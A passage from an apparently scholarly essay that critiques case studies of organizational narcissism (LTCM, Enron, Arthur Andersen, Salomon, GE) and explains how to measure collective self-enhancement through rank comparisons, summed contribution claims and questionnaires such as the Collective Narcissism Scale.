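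The ratio is roughly right, but it means less than it seems to. In *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of American officials, put the fund's assets at over $125 billion at the end of August 1998, against capital of $2.3 billion. That is about 54 to 1. A year earlier the fund had held $126 billion on capital of $6.7 billion, or about 19 to 1, according to a chapter in *Arbitrage* by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who drew on interviews with the partners. The ratio rose because the capital shrank while the assets hardly changed. The partners returned about $2.7 billion to investors at the end of 1997, then lost more than half of the remainder by the end of August.

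The norm of 2 to 1 needs qualifying too. Most hedge funds that reported to regulators were below it, but at least ten sizeable ones were above 10 to 1, and the most leveraged of these exceeded 30 to 1. MacKenzie points out that high leverage does not always mean high risk. LTCM usually bought one security and sold a similar one, so the effects of a change in interest rates on the two cancelled out. Duchon and Burns mention $1.25 trillion in positions that did not appear on the balance sheet, but MacKenzie gives that figure as the notional value of the fund's swaps, contracts to exchange streams of interest payments. The parties never hand over the notional sum, so it was never at risk.

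Nobody disputes that the fund was dangerous. The President's Working Group concluded that its risk models were flawed and that its exposure to certain risks was probably several times that of the big dealers' trading portfolios. LTCM had maintained that its positions were about as risky as owning American shares without borrowing, which was badly wrong. The partners were confident enough to hand back capital without reducing their positions, and this misplaced confidence is better evidence for Stein's diagnosis than the ratio of 50 to 1.

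Still, their lenders and trading partners seem to have believed the same thing. They asked for little information because of the partners' reputations and record, and some also used flawed models. If this was a delusion, it had some remarkable results behind it, as investors had earned about 40 per cent after fees in both 1995 and 1996. The President's Working Group also pointed to a plainer motive for the leverage, namely that managers wanted the highest return, and the highest fees, on each dollar of capital.

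The part of the story about Russia is weaker. About 80 per cent of the positions on LTCM's balance sheet were in the government bonds of seven rich countries. According to *Fear in the Markets*, an article in the London Review of Books, the fund largely avoided risky emerging markets. Russia hurt LTCM mainly by frightening other investors. When the Russian government devalued the rouble and suspended payments on its debt in August 1998, investors around the world rushed into safe assets, and prices that LTCM had expected to converge moved apart.

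Duchon and Burns also write that the partners denied their position even as the markets collapsed around them. Yet after its heavy losses in August, LTCM told its investors that it was looking for new capital. The partners kept trying to raise money in September, and they later gave their creditors an estimate of what a default would cost them. They had trouble selling because their positions were so large. This looks like overconfidence followed by a fairly prompt recognition of the facts, though it came too late to avoid ruin. There is little sign of the defence against evidence that would justify the word "narcissistic".

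MacKenzie's portrait contradicts some of Stein's other attributes. John Meriwether, who founded the fund after leading a celebrated trading group at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, told MacKenzie that mathematics helped but experience of how markets work was more important. At Salomon he would not make a trade until he thought he knew why a price was out of line, and for foreign markets he hired people who had grown up there. His recollections may flatter him. But MacKenzie also describes the head office as a modest low-rise block in suburban Connecticut, the opposite of what an observer would expect from the 2008 table, and this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

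Later writers have exaggerated the story. Fraher, in *Leading Contemporary Organizations*, repeats Stein's diagnosis and adds that the American government bailed the fund out with taxpayers' money. In fact, fourteen private firms put in about $3.6 billion and took 90 per cent of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks and encouraged the firms to settle.

### Enron and the Dabhol warning

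Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, fits the theory better. Duchon and Burns describe executives who spoke with messianic fervour about the new order they would create and paid $100 million to put the company's name on a baseball stadium in Houston. Companies often buy stadium names, but Enron was unusual in how its managers received bad news.

The best example is the Dabhol power project in India, which was so large and politically complicated that Enron hired James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to advise on it. Baker was unenthusiastic and gave many warnings, particularly that the Indian government was not committed to the project. Enron's managers filed his report and largely forgot it. When a newly elected government refused to support Dabhol, much as Baker had feared, the managers doubled their bet. The international division projected a sure winner,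 though every earlier projection had been wrong. Enron lost about $900 million.

An unread report can be a sign of disorganization, and people who have already spent a lot on a project often spend more in the hope of rescuing it. The doubling is harder to excuse, because by then the managers knew that Baker had been right and their own forecasters had been wrong. Duchon and Burns tell a similar story about an executive who tried to warn the chief executive, Ken Lay, that the international businesses were inflating the value of their projects and using improper accounting to hide it. He was out of the door within minutes and never heard back.

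Enron is a poor example of misconduct without intent, however. The theory was supposed to cover cases in which nobody could see the wrong, and some people at Enron evidently could. Duchon and Burns quote Kurt Eichenwald, whose book *Conspiracy of Fools* (2005) is their main source, on employees "smart enough to know how to maneuver around the rules", which implies that they knew the rules existed. Prosecutors later charged many of the top executives. Perhaps greed and ordinary dishonesty explain the frauds, and the culture explains why so few colleagues objected.

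### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, is the case closest to Duchon and Drake's theory. They take it from *Final Accounting* (2003), by Barbara Toffler and Jennifer Reingold. The firm's founder, also called Arthur Andersen, taught his staff to "think straight, talk straight". People at the firm liked to tell how he had refused, early in his career, to approve an important client's inaccurate books. After he died in 1947, his successors kept up his standards for decades. By the 1990s the firm's growth and profits came from consulting, and the consultants' values prevailed over the auditors'. Staff routinely catered to clients and overcharged them.

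Andersen still had ethical standards and ethics training, and even a group of consultants who helped other companies manage their ethics. But people inside the firm assumed they were already ethical and so didn't have "to worry about this stuff". The description of the firm as narcissistic comes from Duchon and Drake, not Toffler.

A sceptic can explain the overcharging by money, since consultants earn more by pleasing clients and billing more hours. Money explains the complacency less well, because the people who ran the ethics consultancy had the tools to examine their own firm and doing so would have cost them little.

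The case also shows a flaw in the claim that narcissistic organizations have no moral traits in their identity. Andersen's people thought of the firm as honest and had the founder's story to support this. In Weaver's terms, the trait still defined them but no longer inclined them to act honestly. Duchon and Drake similarly write that such organizations confuse the image of virtue with its practice. So an observer learns very little from finding that members sincerely describe their organization as ethical, and should ask for the most recent story of someone there who refused a client. If the best story is about a founder who died in 1947, the trait may no longer guide how members act.

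### Salomon Brothers

Duchon and Burns chose Salomon Brothers, the investment bank where Meriwether had made his name, as their example of low self-esteem. Their source is Michael Lewis's memoir *Liar's Poker*. In the mid-1980s, Salomon was profitable but not prestigious, because rival banks looked down on the bond trading it was good at. A top executive told trainees that women at cocktail parties drifted away once they learned he dealt in bonds. Boasting in the press was the quickest way for an employee to lose their job. Traders bullied the sales staff, for instance by spreading rumours that all of them were about to lose their jobs, and the sales staff told customers made-up stories. Management failed to respond when deregulation changed the industry. In 1991 the authorities caught Salomon trying to buy more US Treasury bonds than the law allowed, and imposed what was then the largest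 fine ever on an investment bank.

The low self-esteem label doesn't fit Salomon very well. In the 2008 table, people in a low self-esteem organization take no risks and obsess over rules, but Salomon's traders took large risks for a living and the scandal was about breaking a rule. The executive's story sounds like a rich man's joke. The instruction to stay out of the newspapers may only mean that traders make more money when competitors don't know what they are doing. MacKenzie reports that the bank earned almost $1 billion in two years from one kind of trade in Japan, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its people expected success to elude them.

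Duchon and Burns also describe senior managers who used private elevators to reach their own floor and spoke to staff only by telephone. MacKenzie, however, writes that the head of the firm, John Gutfreund, followed a Salomon tradition by running it largely from a desk on the trading floor. Both accounts may be true of different managers, but they give very different impressions of how well Salomon's leaders knew their own business.

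Duchon and Drake don't mention low self-esteem when they discuss Salomon a year later. They present it alongside Enron as simply an extreme case of narcissism, in which managers felt entitled to their privileges and denied that anything was wrong. The core of LTCM's partners came from Meriwether's group at Salomon, which is awkward for Duchon and Burns, who give LTCM as an example of the high self-esteem form. The same people can behave differently in a new firm, but the two labels may also describe the books about these firms better than the firms themselves.

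Finally, both papers misstate what happened to Salomon. Duchon and Burns write that the bank ceased to be an independent company in 1991, and Duchon and Drake write that neither Enron nor Salomon survived. Enron did collapse, but Salomon lost Gutfreund in 1991 and carried on under new leadership until the financial group Travelers bought its parent company in 1997. Salomon is therefore weaker evidence than Enron that narcissism destroys companies.

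### The two companies they praised

If the theory is sound, the companies that Duchon and Burns called healthy should have done better. One was General Electric under Jack Welch, its chief executive until 2001. Duchon and Burns conceded that GE was a harsh place to work but thought denial couldn't last there, because managers answered for their results and needed to hear about problems in time to fix them.

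In August 2009, less than a year after their article came out, the SEC (2009), the American securities regulator, charged General Electric with accounting fraud. The company paid $50 million to settle, without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC listed four violations in 2002 and 2003. In one, accountants recorded more than $370 million of revenue from locomotives that the company hadn't yet sold. In another, an improper change in accounting for aircraft engine spare parts added $585 million to a year's net earnings. High-level accounting executives or other finance staff had approved all four. The company's own announcement (GE, 2009) referred to "accounting issues", a mild phrase that Brown might have counted as a defence, although any company's lawyers would choose it.

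Welch had left before the violations, so they don't directly refute what Duchon and Burns wrote about his time, but they make it look less secure. According to the SEC, General Electric met or beat analysts' final forecasts every quarter from 1995 until it filed its annual report for 2004, and in one instance the improper accounting kept the run going. Welch was in charge for about two-thirds of that run. A company whose managers were really open to bad news might have been expected to report some. Part of the problem was visible before the article appeared, since the SEC's complaint, quoted in an NYU Law database of enforcement cases, mentions adjustments to the company's accounts through 2006.

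The other model was the clothing company Liz Claiborne. Duchon and Burns praise its plain white offices, its executives' dislike of publicity and its fairness to suppliers. When customers rejected the miniskirts it launched in 1987, the company quickly withdrew them. Their most relevant example concerns the company's pride in not exploiting poor workers. In 1984, human rights groups found evidence that one of its contractors was using a Chinese knitting mill that paid at most 61 cents an hour. The company accepted responsibility and dropped the contractor.

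That is a much better response than denial, and it justifies calling the company proud rather than narcissistic on this point. But dropping a contractor takes little effort and does nothing for the workers in the mill. It would be good to know whether anyone then inspected the other factories.

Duchon and Burns went further and credited Liz Claiborne's success to its healthy narcissism. Yet by their own account, the company lost about two-thirds of its market value in the three years from 1992, and its executives admitted that they had grown complacent. It recovered by 1997, which Duchon and Burns also credit to its character. But after several more years of losses, it sold the Liz Claiborne brand to the department-store chain J.C. Penney in 2011 and changed its own name the following year. The recession and changing fashions may account for most of this later decline, and nothing suggests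 that its managers had become vain. But if outside forces can explain the fall of a healthy company, they may also explain part of the fall of an unhealthy one.

### Judging companies after they fail

Duchon and Burns picked their extreme cases from companies that had already run into serious trouble, which can make a harmless trait look like a cause. Suppose that sixty of a hundred companies are boastful and forty are modest, and that one in ten of each kind fails. Someone who studies only the ten failures will find that six were boastful and may conclude that boasting ruins companies, though it made no difference. To learn whether it does, one would also have to count the boastful companies that did well and the modest ones that failed.

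The books add a further bias. Duchon and Burns say that most of their details come from the popular press, and someone writing about a bankruptcy is likely to pick out the private jets and the ignored memo. Other companies also have jets and ignored memos, but writers have less reason to mention them. MacKenzie similarly thinks popular accounts of LTCM exaggerate how sophisticated its mathematics was. *Liar's Poker* is a partial exception, because Lewis published it before the Treasury bond scandal and so couldn't have shaped his story to explain it.

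Even a correct diagnosis may be little help in predicting when trouble will come. In a later article on Dick Fuld, the head of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, Stein argues that Fuld's narcissism stopped him from accepting a takeover in 2008, when the bank's survival depended on one. But Stein also stresses that Fuld had by then led Lehman successfully for over two decades. An analyst who noticed his narcissism in 1995 and predicted disaster would have seemed wrong until 2008. Fuld was one man, but the same difficulty applies to organizations.

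The Andersen case still shows that an ethics programme can exist alongside indifference to ethics, and the Enron case shows managers rejecting a specific warning and then acting against it a second time. Neither case shows how common such behaviour is, or how much of the damage came from self-regard rather than greed, bad incentives or bad luck. An observer can use the cases to decide what to ask about an existing company, but can't predict its future from the answers.

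A fairer test of the method would ask several judges to sort a few dozen companies into the three forms, using anonymized documents written before anyone knew how the companies would fare. If the judges agreed, that would suggest the categories can be applied consistently, and if the companies they called "healthy" later had fewer scandals, that would support the theory. The questionnaire that Duchon later developed with Denise Rousseau could serve a similar purpose, because employees can fill it in while their company is still doing well.

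## Testing whether a claim of superior virtue is exaggerated

An observer can check whether an organization overrates itself without a theory of why it does so, and while the organization is still thriving. The observer measures collective self-enhancement, which is how far a group's rating of itself exceeds the facts. A large gap doesn't make an organization narcissistic, but an organization with no gap has no inflated self-image to defend, so it isn't narcissistic even if its speeches are pompous.

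If a trustworthy outside ranking exists, the observer can compare it with the organization's ranking of itself. If none exists, the observer can sometimes add up what all the organizations in a field claim and check whether the total makes sense.

### Comparing a self-ranking with an outside one

The criterion discrepancy is the outside rank minus the rank the group gives itself, so a negative number means that the group underrated itself.

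Żemojtel-Piotrowska and colleagues (2021) applied this measure to a country in their second study of communal collective narcissism. The 276 Polish participants ranked Poland against Finland and Slovenia on 14 indicators of morality and competence. On average, they placed Poland 0.78 places too high on the moral indicators and 0.94 on the competence indicators. These errors are large, since the largest possible error with three countries is two places.

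Ignorance could account for some of this. People who know nothing about the three countries and rank them at random will put Poland second on average. If Poland is really third on some indicator, they will overrate it by an average of one place, even if they feel nothing for Poland. Similarly, staff who are guessing will seem to flatter their company if it is near the bottom of its field and to be modest about it if it is at the top.

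The differences between participants are more informative. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring communal collective narcissism overrated Poland more on the moral indicators (β = 0.23), but the scores did not predict overrating on competence. Someone one standard deviation above the average score overrated Poland's morality by about 0.23 standard deviations more than the average participant. Random guessing wouldn't produce that pattern, but the effect is modest, and most of the differences between people had other causes. Asking people whether the world appreciates Poland is therefore a poor substitute for checking what they get wrong about it.

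To use the method on a company, an observer could ask its employees to rank it among named rivals on several indicators, and then ask the rivals' employees to do the same. If the staff of every company rank their own about two places too high, the first company is exaggerating, but no more than is normal. It also helps to ask people who know the industry but work for none of the companies. If they overrate the company as much as its own staff do, the staff have probably believed the same publicity as the outsiders.

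### Adding up the claims

The other method relies on the fact that a group's members can't together have done more than 100 per cent of its work. Schroeder (2017), in *Who's Really Doing the Work*, gives the example of the Beatles song "Eleanor Rigby". John Lennon said he wrote about 70 per cent of the lyrics, and Paul McCartney put his own share at 80 per cent. Their claims add up to 150 per cent, so at least one of them was wrong.

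Schroeder, Caruso and Epley (2016), in *Many hands make overlooked work*, predicted that this kind of excess would grow with group size, because larger groups have more people whose work one can overlook. In one experiment, they randomly assigned 339 visitors at a Chicago science museum to teams of three or six. Each person squeezed a handgrip with a built-in counter as many times as possible in a minute, then estimated what percentage of the team's total they had contributed. In half the teams, members estimated each teammate's share before their own. Overall, people's claims about their own shares added up to about 104 per cent in teams of three and 114 per cent in teams of six. In the teams of six whose members rated only themselves, the total was about 123 per cent.

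The excess was larger where nobody measured contributions. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that Schroeder and her colleagues also studied 699 MBA students who worked in study groups. In groups of eight or more, the students' claimed contributions added up to over 140 per cent. In another experiment, 1,962 people online recalled either a large or a small group they had belonged to. Among those who recalled a large group and estimated only their own contribution, the implied total was nearly 236 per cent. The last figure depends on memory, and the MBA students were already in large or small groups, so the handgrip contest is the best evidence that group size itself increases the excess.

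People take little pride in squeezing a handgrip, so their overclaiming there suggests that inattention to other people is enough to produce it. Other evidence supports this. Schroeder describes a 1979 study by Ross and Sicoly in which husbands and wives overestimated their share of the housework, but were just as likely to overestimate their part in starting arguments and making a mess. In a later series of word-search contests, researchers secretly told some team managers to hinder their own teams, and these managers exaggerated the damage they had done.

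National claims are much larger. Zaromb, Liu and colleagues (*We Made History*, 2018) asked 6,185 students in 35 countries what percentage of world history their country had contributed. The average answer ranged from 11 per cent in Switzerland to 61 per cent in Russia. The 35 averages added up to 1,156 per cent, although most of the world's countries weren't in the survey. If every country's average had been as low as Switzerland's, the total would still have been nearly 400 per cent.

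Zaromb and colleagues called students' high estimates of their own country's contribution to world history national narcissism, but the name is hard to justify. *National narcissism and proportion estimation in surveys*, a critique of the study, points out that the question was vague, that students couldn't answer "don't know", that they may not have realized the countries' shares had to add up to 100, and that nobody knows any country's true share. Students in Russia, Britain and India gave the highest estimates, and those countries probably did contribute more than Norway or New Zealand. The estimates also had little to do with patriotism. According to Singal (2018), in *"National narcissism" is rife, finds survey of 35 countries*, their correlation with national pride and loyalty was about 0.2, so pride explained roughly 4 per cent of the differences. Each country's students also came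 from a single university.

In a similar study of American states, *Collective Narcissism*, Putnam, Ross and colleagues asked 2,898 Americans what percentage of US history their home state had contributed. The average claim ran from 9 per cent for Iowa to 41 per cent for Virginia, and the fifty averages totalled 907 per cent. The question reminded people that there were fifty states whose contributions should add up to 100 per cent, as Putnam told the Association for Psychological Science in *Americans Exaggerate Their Home State's Role in Building the Nation*. So misunderstanding the question can't fully explain the excess, though being bad at percentages may explain a large part of it.

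People also exaggerate the importance of places they have no reason to love. *Why do we overestimate the importance of the country we live in* (Warren, 2020) describes experiments by Morgan Quinn Ross and colleagues in which people read about an invented country called Oloram and estimated how much one of its territories, Adivigan, had contributed to its history. Some read that Oloram had five territories, others that it had 20 or 50. With nothing else to go on, the sensible answers were 20, 5 and 2 per cent, but the average answers were 23, 16 and 12. In another experiment, people who read detailed facts about Adivigan, such as how many financial institutions it had, credited it with 36 per cent of the history of a country with 20 territories, while people who had read almost nothing credited it with 14 per cent.

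A company's inflated claim may not be a sign of vanity, since employees know far more about their own company than about its rivals. But vanity may add to the error. In *Collective overclaiming is related to collective narcissism and numeracy*, Putnam, Yamashiro and colleagues (2024) asked people in 12 American states about their home state. People who scored high on collective narcissism made larger claims, while those who were good with numbers made smaller ones. The researchers concluded that overclaiming probably has several causes.

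### An invented example with five companies

This example applies the two methods to five made-up companies that all say they are unusually responsible. The numbers are also made up. Each company's staff ranked it among the five and estimated its share of all the safety work in the industry. The last two columns show two ways the real shares could be distributed.

| Company | Rank it gives itself | Share it claims | True share, version 1 | True share, version 2 |
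|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| B | 1 | 40% | 25% | 15% |
| C | 1 | 35% | 15% | 20% |
| D | 2 | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| E | 2 | 25% | 5% | 25% |
| Mean rank or total | 1.4 | 175% | 100% | 100% |

The five companies rank themselves 1.4 on average. If nobody ties, their true ranks are 1 through 5, which average 3, so the companies overrate themselves by 1.6 places on average. Their claimed shares also exceed the possible total by 75 percentage points. Both results hold whatever the truth about any one company, so an observer can calculate them without investigating the companies.

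The observer still doesn't know who exaggerated, because the totals are the same in both versions. In version 1, company A is right about its share and its rank, and the other four overrated themselves. In version 2, A claimed more than four times its real share and is last, while D and E are exactly right about their shares. D ranked itself second but is really first.

All five companies rank themselves first or second, but only two can hold those places, so at least three have overrated themselves. At least two must also have overclaimed their shares, because even the four smallest claims add up to 130 per cent. An employee of company A who is sure that A deserves its first place might notice that the staff of B and C are equally sure of theirs. For an observer who knows only that one of these three companies is first, and has no reason to favour any of them, the chance that it is A is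 one in three.

This assumes that the companies mean the same thing by "responsible" and "safety work". If A means publishing the most research, B means having the fewest accidents and C means refusing the most customers, all three could be first. Before adding up their claims, the observer should get each company to say what it claims to be best at. Universities and government bodies may also do some of the safety work, in which case the companies' real shares total less than 100 per cent and their claims are more exaggerated than the sum suggests.

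A total below 100 per cent wouldn't clear anyone either, since one company's exaggeration can hide behind another's modesty.

### Finding out who exaggerated

Showing which member of a group exaggerated requires an outsider's account of what that member did. In the case of "Eleanor Rigby", Schroeder reports that Beatles scholars largely agree that Lennon exaggerated. McCartney's claim was larger, so an observer who blamed whoever claimed more would have blamed the wrong man.

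If no scholars are available, the other members' opinions may do. *Nationalism as a Roadblock to a Transnational, Global World* (Roediger and Jäggi, 2024) describes a study that asked people in eight countries on the Allied side of the Second World War how much of the victory was due to their own country. The claims added up to 309 per cent, with Russians claiming 75 per cent for the Soviet Union. When participants had to divide 100 per cent among all eight countries and an "other" category, the shares they gave their own countries added up to 191 per cent. Finally, the researchers averaged the ratings that each country received from people in the other countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan. The eight averages added up to 86 per cent, which is at least possible, as it leaves a share for the Allies who weren't in the study.

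An observer could apply this design to companies by asking each company's staff to rate only the other companies. Rivals may be jealous, or may share a mistaken view, as the banks that lent to Long-Term Capital Management did. But if a company ranks itself first and all its competitors rank it fourth, it should explain the difference.

It also helps to see how much people's estimates change when they have to think about others. Schroeder mentions an experiment in which Harvard students recalled a team they had worked in. Claims for one task averaged 143 per cent, but nearly 107 per cent among students who had first drawn pictures of their teammates. Someone whose estimate drops that easily was probably just not thinking about other people. An observer can try this with a company's staff by asking them to describe what each rival does about safety before they estimate their own company's share.

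An estimate that hardly moves is harder to interpret, because people who are right have no reason to change their answer much. When they had to consider the other Allies, Russians lowered their claim only from 75 per cent to 64. That could be stubborn pride, but the Soviet Union did an enormous part of the fighting, and Roediger and Jäggi accept that the original claim can be justified for the European war, though not for the war in Asia and the Pacific.

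### How common such claims are

People in most organizations think theirs is special, so a claim of uniqueness is not in itself a warning sign. Joanne Martin and colleagues (1983) studied the stories that people tell to show that their organization is like no other. They identified seven types, each of which turned up in nearly the same form in a wide variety of organizations. In one type, a junior employee makes a powerful boss obey a rule. Arthur Andersen's staff were fond of telling how their founder refused a client's crooked books. The story showed that they thought their firm special, but a similar one could be told at many other firms.

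Individuals also tend to overrate their own morality. Tappin and McKay (2017) asked 270 people to judge themselves and the average person on traits concerning morality, competence and sociability. People know themselves better than they know strangers, so some difference between the two ratings can be reasonable. Tappin and McKay tried to isolate the unreasonable part. They found that nearly everyone unreasonably inflated their own moral qualities, and did so more than for the other traits. This unreasonable part wasn't associated with self-esteem.

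The participants were judging themselves, so it doesn't follow that employees exaggerate their company's morality more than its competence. The Poles in the 2021 study overrated their country slightly more on competence than on morality. Both results still suggest that people normally overrate their own side. An observer can therefore learn almost nothing about whether a mission-driven organization is unusually vain from its claim to be more ethical than its rivals. The observer can learn more from whether its error is clearly larger than that of similar organizations, and most of all from how people there react when someone shows them the error.

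### Choosing a fair outside measure

The calculations are easy, but deciding what counts as the truth is hard. Singal remarks that nobody can objectively assign percentages of world history to countries. Responsibility is a little easier to measure, but a company that ranks fourth on responsibility can always object that the measure was wrong, and that objection may be correct.

Suppose an observer wants to rank ferry companies by how responsible they are about safety. The observer should compare collisions per thousand crossings, because companies that run more crossings will tend to have more collisions. Serious collisions are rare, though, so a single one can move a company from first to last. Near misses are more frequent, but a company that records every one will look worse than a company whose captains don't report them. Safety manuals and training hours are easy to count, but companies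 can easily produce them just to be counted. If a company decided not to run a profitable night service because the harbour was too dangerous, that may be the most responsible decision anyone in the industry made that year, but no public statistic will include it.

The observer has to combine several imperfect indicators, and the result may depend on how they are weighted. It's best to try different weights and report the whole range of results. If a company that claims to be first comes first, second or fourth depending on reasonable weightings, the discrepancy between its claimed and measured rank is zero to three places, and the fair conclusion is that its claim is unproven. If it comes fourth or fifth whatever the weights, it has overrated itself.

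The people who build the measure have interests of their own. A campaign group may give the most weight to the policies it campaigns for, and an auditor may want the company to hire it again next year. The same questions about weights and independence apply to the outside bodies that grade AI companies on safety.

Settling the measure before anyone knows the results helps prevent special pleading on either side. The observer can ask the company's leaders what evidence would show that a rival is more responsible than they are. If they name something that can be checked, and they later rank third on it, they can't easily say it was the wrong thing to check. If they reject every proposed measure but still say they are the most responsible company in the industry, nothing could count against their claim. They may sincerely think that responsibility can't be measured, but then they have no grounds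 for ranking themselves first.

### The company that ranks itself first and is right

Some company has to be first, and that company would be right to say so. Readers who know about the 1,156 per cent may discount every flattering claim by the same amount. That would be unfair to the company whose claim is true, and it would reward rivals who had exaggerated, because readers who discount all claims equally still believe the biggest one.

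An organization can correctly claim to rank first and still exaggerate its virtue, because ranks don't show the size of the gaps. If the best ferry company has 2.0 collisions per thousand crossings and the next has 2.1, its director can correctly call it the safest, but not the only one that takes safety seriously. Claims that use words such as "only" and "unlike" therefore need checking against the scores as well as the ranks. Even the safest company on a dangerous coast may run ferries that nobody should board, so an organization can be more responsible than its rivals without being responsible.

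## Measuring collective narcissism with questionnaires

Psychologists measure collective narcissism by asking people how far they agree with a series of statements about their group. The answers distinguish employees who overrate their company by the same amount but feel differently about it. On learning the company's true ranking, one employee might be unbothered and go on liking her job, while a collective narcissist would take the ranking as further proof that outsiders don't understand the company. The questionnaire measures the attitude in individuals, so a few high scores don't make an organization narcissistic. But a survey can show how many of the staff share the attitude, which nobody can learn from speeches or annual reports.

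### The Collective Narcissism Scale

Golec de Zavala, Cichocka and colleagues published the Collective Narcissism Scale in their 2009 paper, *Collective Narcissism and its Social Consequences*. They took statements from questionnaires on individual narcissism and rewrote them about a group, so that "I am an extraordinary person" became "My group is extraordinary". They asked 263 students at an American university how far they agreed with each of the 23 resulting statements about the United States. They then kept nine, mainly those whose answers correlated most strongly with each other and that experts thought closest to the concept.

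People answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The nine statements include "My group deserves special treatment", "The true worth of my group is often misunderstood" and "It really makes me angry when others criticize my group". Agreeing with one of the nine, about not minding when others overlook the group's achievements, indicates less collective narcissism, so researchers reverse the answers to it, turning a 2 into a 5, before averaging all nine. Suppose an engineer at the ferry company answers 4, 3, 2, 4, 5 and 4 to the first six statements, 2 to the reversed one, and 5 and 4 to the last two. After the reversal her answers add up to 36, so her score is 4.0, a little above the midpoint of 3.5.

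A scale is reliable, in one common sense, if people who agree with one of its statements tend to agree with the others. Researchers measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1, and they usually want at least 0.7. The nine statements scored 0.86 among the American students, 0.84 in a small British sample and 0.74 in a Polish one. The Polish participants answered about groups they chose themselves, which were Poles, Catholics, students of a private university and groups of lower social status. The statements therefore make sense for very different groups. Researchers have since replaced "my group" with "my organization".

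One of the statements that Golec de Zavala and colleagues dropped was "My group is extraordinary." It correlated with the others about as strongly as the weakest statement they kept, but the experts thought it too much like ordinary pride and identification. As a result, none of the nine remaining statements directly describes the group as great. The closest is that the world would be a much better place if the group had a major say in it. Most of the others concern what the group deserves and how badly outsiders treat it.

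This creates a problem for anyone who uses the scale on a real organization. The staff of an underrated hospital could correctly agree that people misunderstand its worth. According to *Collective narcissism and White supremacy*, collective narcissism differs from a sense that one's group suffers injustice or unequal treatment. Some of the nine statements separate the two better than others. A nurse who wants her hospital to get a fair hearing has no reason to say that it deserves special treatment, so the observer should look at the answers to each statement as well as the average.

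Golec de Zavala and colleagues tested whether their scale identifies people who admire their group and think that others don't. In a study of 262 Poles, those who valued Poland highly scored higher (β = 0.51), and those who thought other people valued Poland scored lower (β = −0.14). Both results fit the definition, but scores seem to depend much more on admiration than on feeling unrecognized.

### Asking about virtue

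People can think their group is great for many reasons, such as its tolerance or trustworthiness (Golec de Zavala, 2019). The nine statements don't specify the reason, so if the staff of a company that advertises its responsibility score high, they may feel that outsiders underrate their virtue, or only their cleverness.

Żemojtel-Piotrowska and colleagues wrote a separate questionnaire for the moral form of the belief, the Communal Collective Narcissism Inventory, and used it in their Polish ranking study. It has seven statements, such as "Very few other groups are as moral as mine". In that study, scores predicted only errors about Poland's morality, as one would want from a measure of moral vanity. Psychologists still treat the two forms separately. For example, Żemojtel-Piotrowska and Knezovic (2024), in *Agentic collective narcissism and communal collective narcissism*, asked whether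 each form predicted what people believed and did during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The communal inventory is the better main instrument for a mission-driven organization because the claim in dispute is a moral one. But someone can agree calmly and correctly with a statement like the one above, as the staff of a charity that an auditor has ranked first for honesty would. The statement also contains no grievance about recognition. The observer should therefore add a five-statement short form of the Collective Narcissism Scale and four statements about whether people are glad to belong, which brings the questionnaire to sixteen statements.

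If the observer changes "other groups" to "other companies", the staff of a solar-panel firm may compare themselves with tobacco companies and agree with the statement without any vanity. A specific comparison, such as "the other firms in our industry", is better. New wording can also change how people understand a statement, so the observer should recalculate the reliability from the new answers.

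### Questionnaires about the organization

In 2015, Mary Beth Rousseau and Dennis Duchon published a scale intended to measure organizational narcissism itself instead of a member's belief. Its four dimensions cover entitlement and superiority, denial and rationalization, and self-aggrandizement and exhibitionism. The scale therefore follows Brown's list of defences closely, unlike the other two questionnaires.

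Employees are poor witnesses to some of this, however. They can report that their company boasts or that the directors expect privileges. But an employee who believes that the ferry company had no warning of the steering fault won't report that anyone denied it, so the more successful the denial, the fewer people will mention it. Former employees may see it more clearly, though some have a grudge. The denial items are probably most useful where the staff disagree. If the engineers say that managers ignore bad news and the press office says they don't, the observer knows which department's files to read.

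Rousseau and Duchon also compared scores on their scale with firms' financial performance, efficiency, satisfaction and commitment. They called their findings preliminary but concluded that organizational narcissism can benefit the firm. This seems plausible, since people may work harder for a company they think is special, and investors and customers may believe its boasting.

Causation could also run the other way, because a few good years can make a modest company conceited. And if the same people rated both the company's self-regard and its performance, those in a cheerful mood would have rated both highly. An outcome that is good for a firm may also be bad for others. The lender with the hidden fee would probably do well on all four measures until its borrowers noticed the fee. So a company's success is no evidence that its self-image is accurate, and a high score is no reason to expect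 a failing business.

The dissertation *Measuring Organizational Arrogance* offers a shorter scale for a related idea. It defines arrogance as a culture, shaped by leaders, in which people's sense of superiority leads them to overrate the organization's abilities and disparage others. The scale has five items and a high alpha, 0.922, but alpha shows only that the answers agree with one another. Five versions of a question about whether leaders are arrogant would get a high alpha even if the staff were wrong about their leaders.

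### How people treat their colleagues

These scores matter to companies because people who are narcissistic about a group are more willing to use its members for their own ends. Cichocka and colleagues found this mostly with the five-statement form of the Collective Narcissism Scale. They argue that such people value the group for how it reflects on them.

In the first study, 179 employees at one branch of a large international corporation read three short descriptions of situations at work and said how they would act. Those who scored high on collective narcissism were more inclined to keep important information to themselves, to hope to take over a colleague's job, and to report a rule-breaking colleague for their own benefit. The situations were imaginary, so the answers are evidence of what people were willing to admit they might do.

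The next study included 181 Polish adults from various organizations, split about evenly among line staff, junior or middle managers, and senior managers. Each described a real coworker and then rated four statements about that person, such as "I tend to contact this person only when I need something from him/her". People who scored higher on collective narcissism used their coworkers slightly more, with a correlation of 0.19. People who were happier to work for their organization used them slightly less, with a correlation of −0.16.

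Collective narcissism scores may partly reflect ordinary selfishness. The rivalry part of the individual narcissism questionnaire includes statements such as "I want my rivals to fail". Its correlation with exploiting coworkers was 0.34, compared with 0.19 for collective narcissism. When Cichocka and colleagues took individual narcissism and self-esteem into account, the weight of collective narcissism fell from 0.36 to 0.23. The remaining link suggests that the attitude to the organization matters in its own right, but questions about rivalry would better identify employees who exploit their colleagues.

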